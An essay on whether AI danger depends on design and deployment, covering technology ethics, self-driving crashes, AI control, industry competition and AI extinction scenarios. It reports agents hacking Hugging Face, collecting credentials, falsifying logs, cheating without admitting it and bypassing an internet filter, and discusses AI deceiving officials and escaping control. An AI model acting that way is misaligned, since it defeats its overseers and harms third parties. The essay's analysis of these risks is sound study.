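Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will collect widely useful resources and try to stay in operation. These agents did collect passwords and access that would be useful for many purposes, but some also volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while getting information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own task would have no reason to do this, but one that had adopted the group's goals might, and OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from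 one another among the causes of the incident. If that is right, an agent given a harmless task can pick up a more harmful goal from other agents.

Nearly all of this relies on what the agents wrote while they worked, which is incomplete evidence. AISI found that when models cheated, they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

According to The Decoder, METR has said that a proper investigation would need independent researchers to run the same models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. A simpler experiment would be to put the agents back on their impossible tasks and tell them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If they hand in the flag and stop, they were probably after the score, but if they go on breaking into things,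 they were after something else.

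## The view that danger depends on design and deployment

According to the design-and-deployment view, an AI system's danger depends on how people build it and what they let it do. Much of the view's appeal is that a company can limit what its AI agents have access to without knowing their goals. People often mistake it for the simpler view that technology is neutral and only its users are dangerous. It also differs from the bleaker view that some technologies are dangerous no matter how people build them.

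### Guns, bridges and benches

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the view that technology is value-neutral in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). According to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that an object contains values in an interesting sense only if people can detect them in it, and that they can't. He asks his critics to point to the value on the plans of a bridge or, if it is in the finished bridge, to say whether it has a colour and how much it weighs.

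Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous example in Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986). Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, deliberately made some 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses. This kept poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from the beach. Historians dispute the story, but if it is true, the overpasses kept blocking buses long after Moses died, however well-meaning the bus drivers were.

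Miller thinks a design may work better when nobody notices the value it embodies. Few people who sit on a city bench with bars between the seats realise that the bars stop homeless people from lying down. He proposes that a feature embodies a value if it serves a purpose that carries that value and has no other reasonable justification.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's criticism unconvincing but also rejects Pitt's conclusion. A list of only a bridge's weight and colour leaves out what the bridge is for, which historians can research like anything else. An object can also do harm that nobody intended. Both philosophers mention a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Miller asks what might happen if a self-driving car's camera had a similar fault.

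Even if Pitt is right about values, that matters little to the question of danger. The design-and-deployment view needs only the claim that a change in design can make harm more or less likely when the users and their intentions stay the same. For example, a pistol with a worn safety catch can go off when someone drops it, even if its owner has good character.

The danger of an object also depends on where people use it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that even a pistol isn't quite neutral, because it makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger.

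### When the machine picks the act

Pitt's slogan is most convincing when he tells the gunman, "You choose to use this machine to commit that act." Someone who fires a pistol chooses both the victim and the moment. The slogan fits the autonomous drone over the bridge less well, because its operator chose to launch it but not whom it would attack. It hardly fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no person chose that act.

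A defender of neutrality can answer that people still built the agents and switched them on. The researcher Dominik Schlienger gives a version of this reply in the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*. He holds that the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand, and that AI's harms result directly from "(sloppy) human thinking".

Schlienger may well be right about who is to blame, but his comparison of AI to a hammer doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations while GPT-5.5 never did. The testers gave both models the same tasks, so the difference must have come from the models.

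### Technologies that no design makes safe

Moses could have built higher bridges, but Winner says some technologies leave people much less room to choose. His clearest example is the atom bomb. He argues that whoever owns one has to keep it under a rigid chain of command, because handling it unpredictably would be too dangerous. Winner was writing about power, but a similar distinction applies to danger. Engineers can make a bomb less likely to go off by accident, but any bomb that works will endanger the city it is dropped on.

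Some people, including Roman Yampolskiy, think that nobody could permanently control a superintelligence, which would put it in the same class. If they are right, the decision that matters is whether to build one at all, which Winner calls a "yes or no" choice, and careful engineering afterwards would not solve the problem. The design-and-deployment view assumes that a safer version exists and that people would still want to use it.

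Plutonium, which Winner discusses, is a case in between. It can fuel reactors, but terrorists might steal it. A country could use it safely, but perhaps only with background checks, wiretaps and informers in the nuclear industry. Similarly, a powerful AI system might be safe under constant guard that few companies would keep up for long. Whether to call such a system safe depends on how much vigilance it is reasonable to expect.

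### Safety as a property of whole systems

Defenders of the design-and-deployment view argue that the danger from most of today's AI depends on choices people can make, so it isn't a fixed property of AI. They say that engineers use much the same methods to build systems that hurt people and systems that don't, and that when one system does harm and a similar one doesn't, investigators can find the choices that made the difference.

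Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, looks for those choices across the whole system, including its managers and regulators. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of all of these together, and that engineers can't assess it by testing parts one at a time. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably without any part failing. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal, and that its software, following its specification, took the signal for a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

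Waymo's driverless taxis had a much milder failure of this kind in San Francisco in December 2025. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes how a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened the traffic lights in a third of the city. The cars treated each dead light as a four-way stop, as their engineers intended, and sometimes sent a remote team requests to confirm that they could go. Requests came in faster than the team could answer them, so cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

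Testing one car wouldn't have revealed this problem. Suppose the team can answer six requests a minute. If two arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If ten arrive, the queue grows by four a minute, and after half an hour 120 cars are stuck, possibly in front of an ambulance. The remedy could be to change the AI so that each car sends fewer requests, but more staff or a rule taking cars off the road during a blackout could also work without changing the AI.

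### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds. According to BTW Media, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Each time, it discarded useful information about her earlier movement, so it was slow to detect that she was crossing. It didn't determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

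The car was travelling at roughly 40 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is plenty of room to stop, but only about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. The person Uber employed to take over in an emergency was streaming a television programme on her phone, and she looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when a machine usually works. The company had turned off the car's automatic emergency braking. The investigators could therefore identify several decisions by engineers and managers that, if made differently, might have saved Herzberg's life.

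Her death also counted against Uber's overall safety record. Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) reported that the company's test cars had covered about 3 million miles, whereas American drivers were involved in one death for every 86 million miles. If Uber's cars had been as safe as those drivers, the chance of at least one death in 3 million miles would have been 1 − e^(−3/86), or about 3.4%. A death would therefore have been very unlikely, though this one doesn't prove that the cars were less safe.

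### Waymo's record

Waymo was testing cars at the same time, with the same broad approach of sensors, learned image recognition and a person ready to take over. Its cars averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions, compared with 13 for Uber's. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a cautious company may tell its drivers to intervene sooner and some roads are harder than others. But a difference in roads is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

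Waymo later removed the human driver. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, including Waymo researchers, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles in the company's cars. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over that distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In 2024, Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* had called the safety advantages of self-driving cars "aspirational".

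Ingram's personal blog relays two problems that bias comparisons like this in opposite directions. About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, while self-driving companies have to report even minor damage, so a careless comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo's cars have mostly made short, low-speed trips on well-lit city streets, where serious crashes should be rarer anyway, so a fair comparison has to use human drivers on similar streets.

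The study also covers too few miles to draw much of a conclusion about deaths. At one death per 86 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 0.66 deaths on average over the same distance, and would have about an even chance of none. Waymo could therefore have no deaths over that distance and still be no better than human drivers at avoiding them.

The comparison between the companies still supports the first step of the defenders' argument, that similar methods can produce safer and more dangerous systems. It supports the next step less fully. Investigators traced Uber's crash to particular choices, but the choices that prevent accidents are often harder to identify, and nobody can say how much of Waymo's good record comes from better sensors, more testing, slower streets or years of additional progress.

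### AI as normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended this way of thinking to AI in general, in an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis that a long chain of causes connects an improvement in a model to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks appear "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". On this view, companies, customers and governments can intervene at many points along the chain, and needn't worry so much about how fast the models improve.

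They expect AI to change work slowly because organisations adopt technology slowly, but their argument about safety is different. As they acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, so the danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. For accidents, they rely on controlling the system through external limits that it can't remove by improving itself, which they think people can do without solving alignment. For example, a hospital might fit a drug pump with a valve that can't open far enough to deliver a lethal dose, whatever command the software sends.

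The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to separate development from deployment, because a model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of it. Defenders of this view can reply that giving agents hacking tasks and tools counts as deployment in any sense that matters for safety. That is a good reply, but it means that deployment begins inside the laboratory, often before customers or regulators know that a model exists, so some of their chances to intervene come too late.

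### Can makers choose what training produces?

An engineer who reads Uber's program can find and change the part that discarded a pedestrian's earlier movements, but when training produces a bad tendency in a language model, there may be no such part to find. Li and colleagues wrote the scoring for their model themselves, yet they discovered that it had learned to fool a timer only when they inspected its results. Defenders of this view who say that people chose such a tendency must mean that people chose a training procedure without knowing everything it would produce.

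IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that human error remains when a car has no driver, but moves from the driving to the earlier work of writing the code. A driver's mistake usually shows immediately, while a coding mistake can go unnoticed in thousands of cars until a particular kind of junction or truck triggers it, which makes it much harder to guard against.

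*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares the people who evaluate AI to the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The operators couldn't accurately determine what was happening inside the reactor. Evaluators similarly can't confirm that whatever makes a model behave well in tests will also do so in use. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the plant had to fail. Designers can build instruments that show operators more, and a reactor can have a containment building in case the instruments mislead them.

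Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on external safeguards to control AI. They wrote in 2025 that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and doesn't require scientific breakthroughs. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control is enough. The agents' escape in July suggests that control can be hard even for one of the best-resourced AI companies.

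But OpenAI estimated afterwards that its usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of such behaviour more than 100-fold. If that is right, control achieves a great deal even when nobody fully understands the model. The number of incidents might fall by less, because a company that added the safeguards and then ran 100 times as many agents would have about as many incidents as before.

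People can choose an AI system's training procedure, tests and barriers, and these choices change the risk a great deal. But they can't yet choose the goals a system learns as directly as engineers choose the height of a bridge, so choosing well may not be enough to make AI safe.

### Defects that appear after release

Waymo had to recall its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes further incidents after the recall. The article is still optimistic, because a human driver who passes a school bus may not learn from it, while a properly tested update can change thousands of cars at once. But a bad update can spread just as widely and cause a whole fleet to make the same mistake.

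Chatbots have produced bigger surprises than cars have. Narayanan and Kapoor say that hardly anyone foresaw how excessive flattery by chatbots would harm some users, while many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which hadn't happened by 2025. They see this as a reason to prepare for unpredicted problems, since no one can predict them all. That means accepting that a defect may harm someone before anyone can correct it.

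Aviation shows how much safer a technology can become when people learn from its failures. The NTSB works out the causes of each crash, and *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, partly credits the lessons for the fact that nobody anywhere died in a commercial passenger jet crash in 2017. Reaching that point took decades, and many people died along the way. It also depended on investigators having wreckage to study and on the industry being able to ground its planes.

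A company can learn about a system with less risk of harm by releasing it in stages. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends that each stage require positive evidence of safety, and that the company agree in advance on what would make it go back a stage. It also recommends gathering new evidence for every generation of models. A long clean record for last year's model doesn't guarantee that the new one is safe, because the new one may be able to do things the old one couldn't.

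Waiting makes a technology harder to change, however. Winner observed that people have by far the greatest freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that this freedom disappears for all practical purposes once they have put money and habits into it. A hospital that has used an AI system for ten years to set doses may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to set them by hand. It then couldn't switch the system off at short notice, even if the defect were obvious and the remedy well known.

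### Does competition take the choice away?

An engineer may know how to make a system safer but work for a company that can't afford the delay. IEEE Spectrum expects makers of self-driving cars to cut corners unless governments regulate them and the industry sets clear standards. *Companies Are Racing to Make Self-Driving Cars. But Why?* provides some evidence for this, reporting that Tesla let its cars illegally roll through stop signs until the federal government forced a recall.

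Anthropic supplied a clearer example in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy to remove a pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The rule has a sensible reason behind it, since if one careful company stops while three careless ones carry on, the world may end up with the careless companies' models. But if every company adopted the rule, at most one would pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead. In a close race none would have such a lead, so none would pause, even if they all privately believed that their safeguards were inadequate and each was acting reasonably on its own.

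OpenAI's conduct later in the year suggests that competition doesn't remove the choice entirely. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

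A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Giving up a flagship product at that stage is expensive, and no law had forced OpenAI to do it. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training for several weeks in August, although it had dropped its pledge six months earlier.

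These decisions are good evidence that companies can stop, but weaker evidence that they will stop in time. OpenAI paused training after its agents had done something alarming, and it decided for itself how long the pauses would last. Between the pauses, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. The most encouraging case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it found the problem in internal tests before the public had the model. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have shelved the model without a summer of bad publicity, or if a rival had been about to release something better.

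*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes how such decisions can go wrong gradually. People depart a little from safe practice, nothing bad happens, and they begin to treat the departure as normal. NASA's managers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. In May, two months before the attack, one team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet. The paper proposes giving safety staff the power to delay a release, without letting managers under pressure to ship overrule them. This would help against pressure inside a company, but a board that fears bankruptcy can still abolish the safety team.

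### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a response to the problem of competition that doesn't depend on any AI company's restraint. For example, a hospital can keep its pumps off the internet even if competition keeps OpenAI from stopping. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and contrast it with efforts to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

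Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would need to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control where researchers could travel. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the effort could fail at once.

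People who hold this view prefer to follow the example of computer security. For years, automated tools have found certain software flaws better than any unaided human. Attackers could download these tools free, but so could defenders, who also had better access to the programs they were protecting. Software makers found and repaired many of the flaws first, and some paid outsiders to report more. For biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

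This is a persuasive case for doing these things, though less so for relying on them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition in computer security was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also admit that the American government, which would have to coordinate much of the work, is bad at this sort of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts at resilience "uneven and largely untested". Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months might give a hospital the time it needs to repair its software, so the two approaches can work together, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept.

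### Regulation and liability

Regulation deals with competition more directly, because a rule that binds every company removes the advantage of ignoring it. After Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, so Uber had to stop testing there even if it fell further behind Waymo. Two years later, the company sold its self-driving unit. Defenders of the design-and-deployment view disagree about how far such rules should go. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restrictions on what companies may release, especially those based on anticipated harm. But their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, according to a review of their essay in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship.

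But their distinction depends on the question in dispute. A government can wait for harm to appear and then regulate AI if it resembles electricity, but waiting is a terrible policy if a future system resembles Winner's bomb. A regulator who doesn't know which it is could still require independent testing and honest reporting of accidents, which are useful in either case and far less restrictive than a ban.

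Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, works without a regulator having to predict what will go wrong. It can also shift the cost of an accident towards whoever made the important choices, though it didn't reliably do so in the Uber case. Arizona prosecutors criminally charged the operator, not the company that had hired her, supervised her badly and turned off the brake. A driverless taxi has no operator in the car, so its maker is the obvious defendant and has a stronger reason to prevent the crash.

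A court usually has to find out what went wrong before it can hold a maker liable. The NTSB could reconstruct the moments before the car hit Herzberg to a tenth of a second because the car had recorded them. Investigators of AI agents also have records, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified theirs.

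## From single deaths to human extinction

After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona's governor could order the company's other test cars off the state's roads. Anyone who claims that AI could kill everybody has to explain why no governor, engineer or army would stop it in time.

A higher death toll alone doesn't explain how AI could cause human extinction. If a software error made every hospital pump in the world deliver a lethal dose on the same night, it would be a direct threat to human life and one of the worst disasters in history. But nearly everyone would survive because they weren't in hospital, and they would disconnect the pumps the next morning.

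Sienicki and Sienicki trace how a sudden catastrophe could end in extinction. Their chain has seven stages, which come down to four claims:

1. AI starts or worsens a process that kills people.
2. The process spreads across the world.
3. Everyone who tries to stop it fails.
4. No surviving population is left.

Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the next. The faulty pumps support the first two claims but not the third. The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, so they bear mostly on the third claim, by showing that agents can get past barriers their makers had tested. They are not evidence for the fourth. Even an enormous disaster might not cause extinction, because people live on remote islands and in the Arctic, and they adapt. This is easy to forget because almost any disaster on that scale feels like the end of the world.

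Sienicki and Sienicki also separate extinction from two other permanent disasters. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but lose all influence over the future. Many published probabilities of "doom" combine these outcomes.

### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill every human, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate global warming.

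The heating scenario was the most likely to kill everyone. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team thought that enough of them could leave people nowhere to live. But the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

### Nuclear war

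Vermeer's team argues that nuclear weapons could not end all human life, contrary to a common belief that Scripps News repeated in September 2026 when it ran a CNN report on the extinction debate. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

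That judgement about physics and farming could be wrong, and the team itself warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. But it addresses the fourth claim, which most warnings about AI and nuclear weapons omit.

A nuclear war that left survivors could still kill billions, so it matters how AI might start one. The team considered three ways:

- A government gives AI a role in the decision to launch. The threat is direct if the software can launch on its own, and mediated if it advises an officer who has time to check.
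- AI deceives the people in charge. If it spends months persuading a president that a rival is preparing to attack, and she consults her advisers before ordering a strike, the threat is mediated. If it fakes the radar data in front of an officer with eight minutes to respond, he is in much the same position as the nurse with the mislabelled syringe, and the threat is direct.
- AI takes control of the weapons without permission, which would be a direct threat.

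RAND's researchers concluded that strict safeguards in the command systems prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The researchers added that this could change if governments brought AI models into the chain of decisions or the models gained unauthorised access.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI agent could log in to a missile silo. It is less reassuring about an AI that can deceive people, which might trick someone into carrying malware inside. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to be carried in on a USB drive.

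### Engineered disease

RAND's team took disease more seriously. It could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

If a disease infected all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive and killed 99.99% of them, about 830,000 would survive. If 1% of people cut themselves off before it reached them, 83 million would survive even if it killed everyone who caught it. A deadlier disease would not kill these people either, so anyone who wanted extinction would have to keep hunting for isolated communities long after the pandemic had begun.

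An AI system that tried this would also lose most of the people who provide the electricity, chips and repairs it needs, because they would be dead or in hiding. RAND's researchers expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

The argument in September 2026 was mainly about an earlier step, whether AI could get such a disease made at all. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told CNN that people already ask AI which experiments to run in the laboratory. He found it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that a self-improving system might not need to trick anyone, since it could use an automated laboratory.

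Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. Everything has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. If a good design were enough, he said, drug development would be easy. He also pointed out that chemical weapons are rare even though instructions for making them are already public, and he credited laws, policing and control of the supplies.

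Xing's objection works well against anyone who treats a weapon's design as a finished weapon, but less well against Larsen, whose imagined victim already has a laboratory, supplies and practical skills. Even if Larsen were completely right on this point, he would have established only the first of the four claims.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured part of what Larsen and Xing were arguing about. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

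Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that companies normally add.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models had made no difference, their users would have done at least this well about three times out of four, so this result is no sign that the models helped.

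But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. On the main outcome, the uncertainty range for the success rate of people with models runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times it. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the tasks, since a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

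The models sometimes hindered their users. They often produced wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and users found them less helpful by the end than near the beginning. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

This is much better evidence than a model's score on a written biology test, because the participants had to do the work with their hands. But it was already dated by the autumn of 2026, when the best models were far more capable than those of mid-2025. It also doesn't show what an experienced biologist could do with AI. The result suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners a modest benefit at most, and it is not a good reason to feel reassured about newer models.

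AI companies have another kind of evidence, from monitoring their users. In September 2026, Anthropic said that a filter had blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal to study increasingly harmful mutations of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. The case shows that people make such requests, but not how much Claude would have helped. Companies also can't count the requests their filters miss.

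Most biological scenarios are mediated threats, because a person decides to make and release the disease. In RAND's scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack. Larsen's scenario would be direct if the technician believed she was making a vaccine. Soares's would also be direct, because the laboratory is automated and no person would decide to make or release the disease. More help for novices would make mediated outbreaks more likely, but it wouldn't help anyone find the 83 million people in isolation.

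### Loss of control

RAND's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity by any of the three methods the team examined: the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep running without people. People who fear losing control of AI think the team chose the wrong starting point.

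The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about extinction, made this case a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after roughly one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. If an AI system took control in a similar way, it could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

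This is a strong objection to judging AI only by whether it could kill everyone in a single attack. The fourth claim becomes much easier to satisfy if nobody is left who can resist. But most of those 9 million people survived the occupation, because the occupiers wanted their labour and their country more than their deaths. A system in control of the world would still need a reason to kill everyone, or at least be indifferent to their deaths. The bombers also came with an army of people, and an AI system would need a substitute for that army.

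For now, AI would need people to keep it running. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that humans mine the metals, run the power stations and build the chips. They think a superintelligence would see that it depends on people, as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. Any shift to an economy without human labour would happen in many visible steps, and people could intervene at each one.

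Soares worries about the same steps. He says that once robots can build power stations, and factories that make more robots, "at some point you silently cross the point of no return". He and Richards and colleagues agree about what to watch but disagree about whether people would stop in time. These steps were still a long way off in September 2026, when Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own dates for selling a humanoid robot, let alone one that builds others. But seeing the steps may not be enough to make people stop, because each new automated factory would make somebody money and it wouldn't be obvious which one to refuse.

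The other dispute is about intention. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Soares replies, in effect, that a system with goals nobody intended could make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to kill anyone.

Richards and colleagues use an example from the late Devonian period to show that intelligence isn't what drives other species extinct, but the example also supports Soares. More than 350 million years ago, plants spread, diversified and altered the atmosphere, which biologists think helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. The plants had no such objective, so extinction as a side effect is possible, even if Vermeer is right that nobody could hunt down the last survivors of a pandemic by accident. Unlike the plants, however, a machine would face victims who were trying to stop it.

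If an AI system killed people in this way, the threat would be direct. It would be structural if people gradually handed over responsibilities to many different systems until they could no longer take any of them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over work doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they keep a realistic way to reverse it. Even if people lost that option, they might all survive.

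### Can anyone test the claim?

In September, Khlaaf objected mainly to the method, saying that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove, or it starts to resemble a religious argument. Xing wanted a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before anyone made laws based on such a claim. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving".

Soares doesn't think the details of how AI would cause extinction matter much. The AI he fears could start from almost nothing and develop its own nuclear weapons, or something better, so it wouldn't need to steal anyone's. His position is very hard to refute, because if a critic shows that one method wouldn't work, he can answer that a superintelligence would find another.

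His argument has some merit. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict that she will lose without predicting a single move. But she can do so because grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times, and because the rules of chess limit what a grandmaster can do to moves she already knows. There is no such record of people competing against a superintelligence, and nobody knows how far intelligence alone would get it past the obstacles Xing described, such as experiments that take time.

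Waiting to see what happens is a weak test of extinction forecasts. If AI did kill everyone, no one would be left to record the result. Human survival to September 2036 won't refute Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, because an estimate like that still makes survival more likely. A weather forecaster can show over hundreds of days that her 10% forecasts of rain are reliable, but a forecast of human extinction can't be checked that way because there is only one human species.

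The separate steps toward extinction are easier to test than the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues tested whether models help beginners in a laboratory. Other researchers could test whether robots can keep a power station running for a year without human maintenance, or how often an agent persuades a worker to break a safety rule. If machines kept failing at these tasks, the case that extinction could come soon would be much weaker. Success at all of them would still not prove that a system would combine the steps and complete them, but less of the argument would rest on speculation.

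### Where the numbers come from

Hubinger's figure, like the others in circulation, is a judgement rather than a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several estimates of p(doom), the field's term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this sort. Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Dario Amodei between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun gave no number but thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the methods behind today's AI, says 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

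Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between zero and 10%. His team doubted that such predictions were very useful to policymakers.

Two people who give the same probability may still disagree. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. They also have different periods in mind. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 is about 0.2% a year. The annual risk is almost five times as great in the first case.

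### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) shows how he reached his estimate. He divided the argument into six premises, estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these probabilities. The last two columns of the table change only the third and fifth estimates, to show how much the result depends on them.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
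|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
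| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
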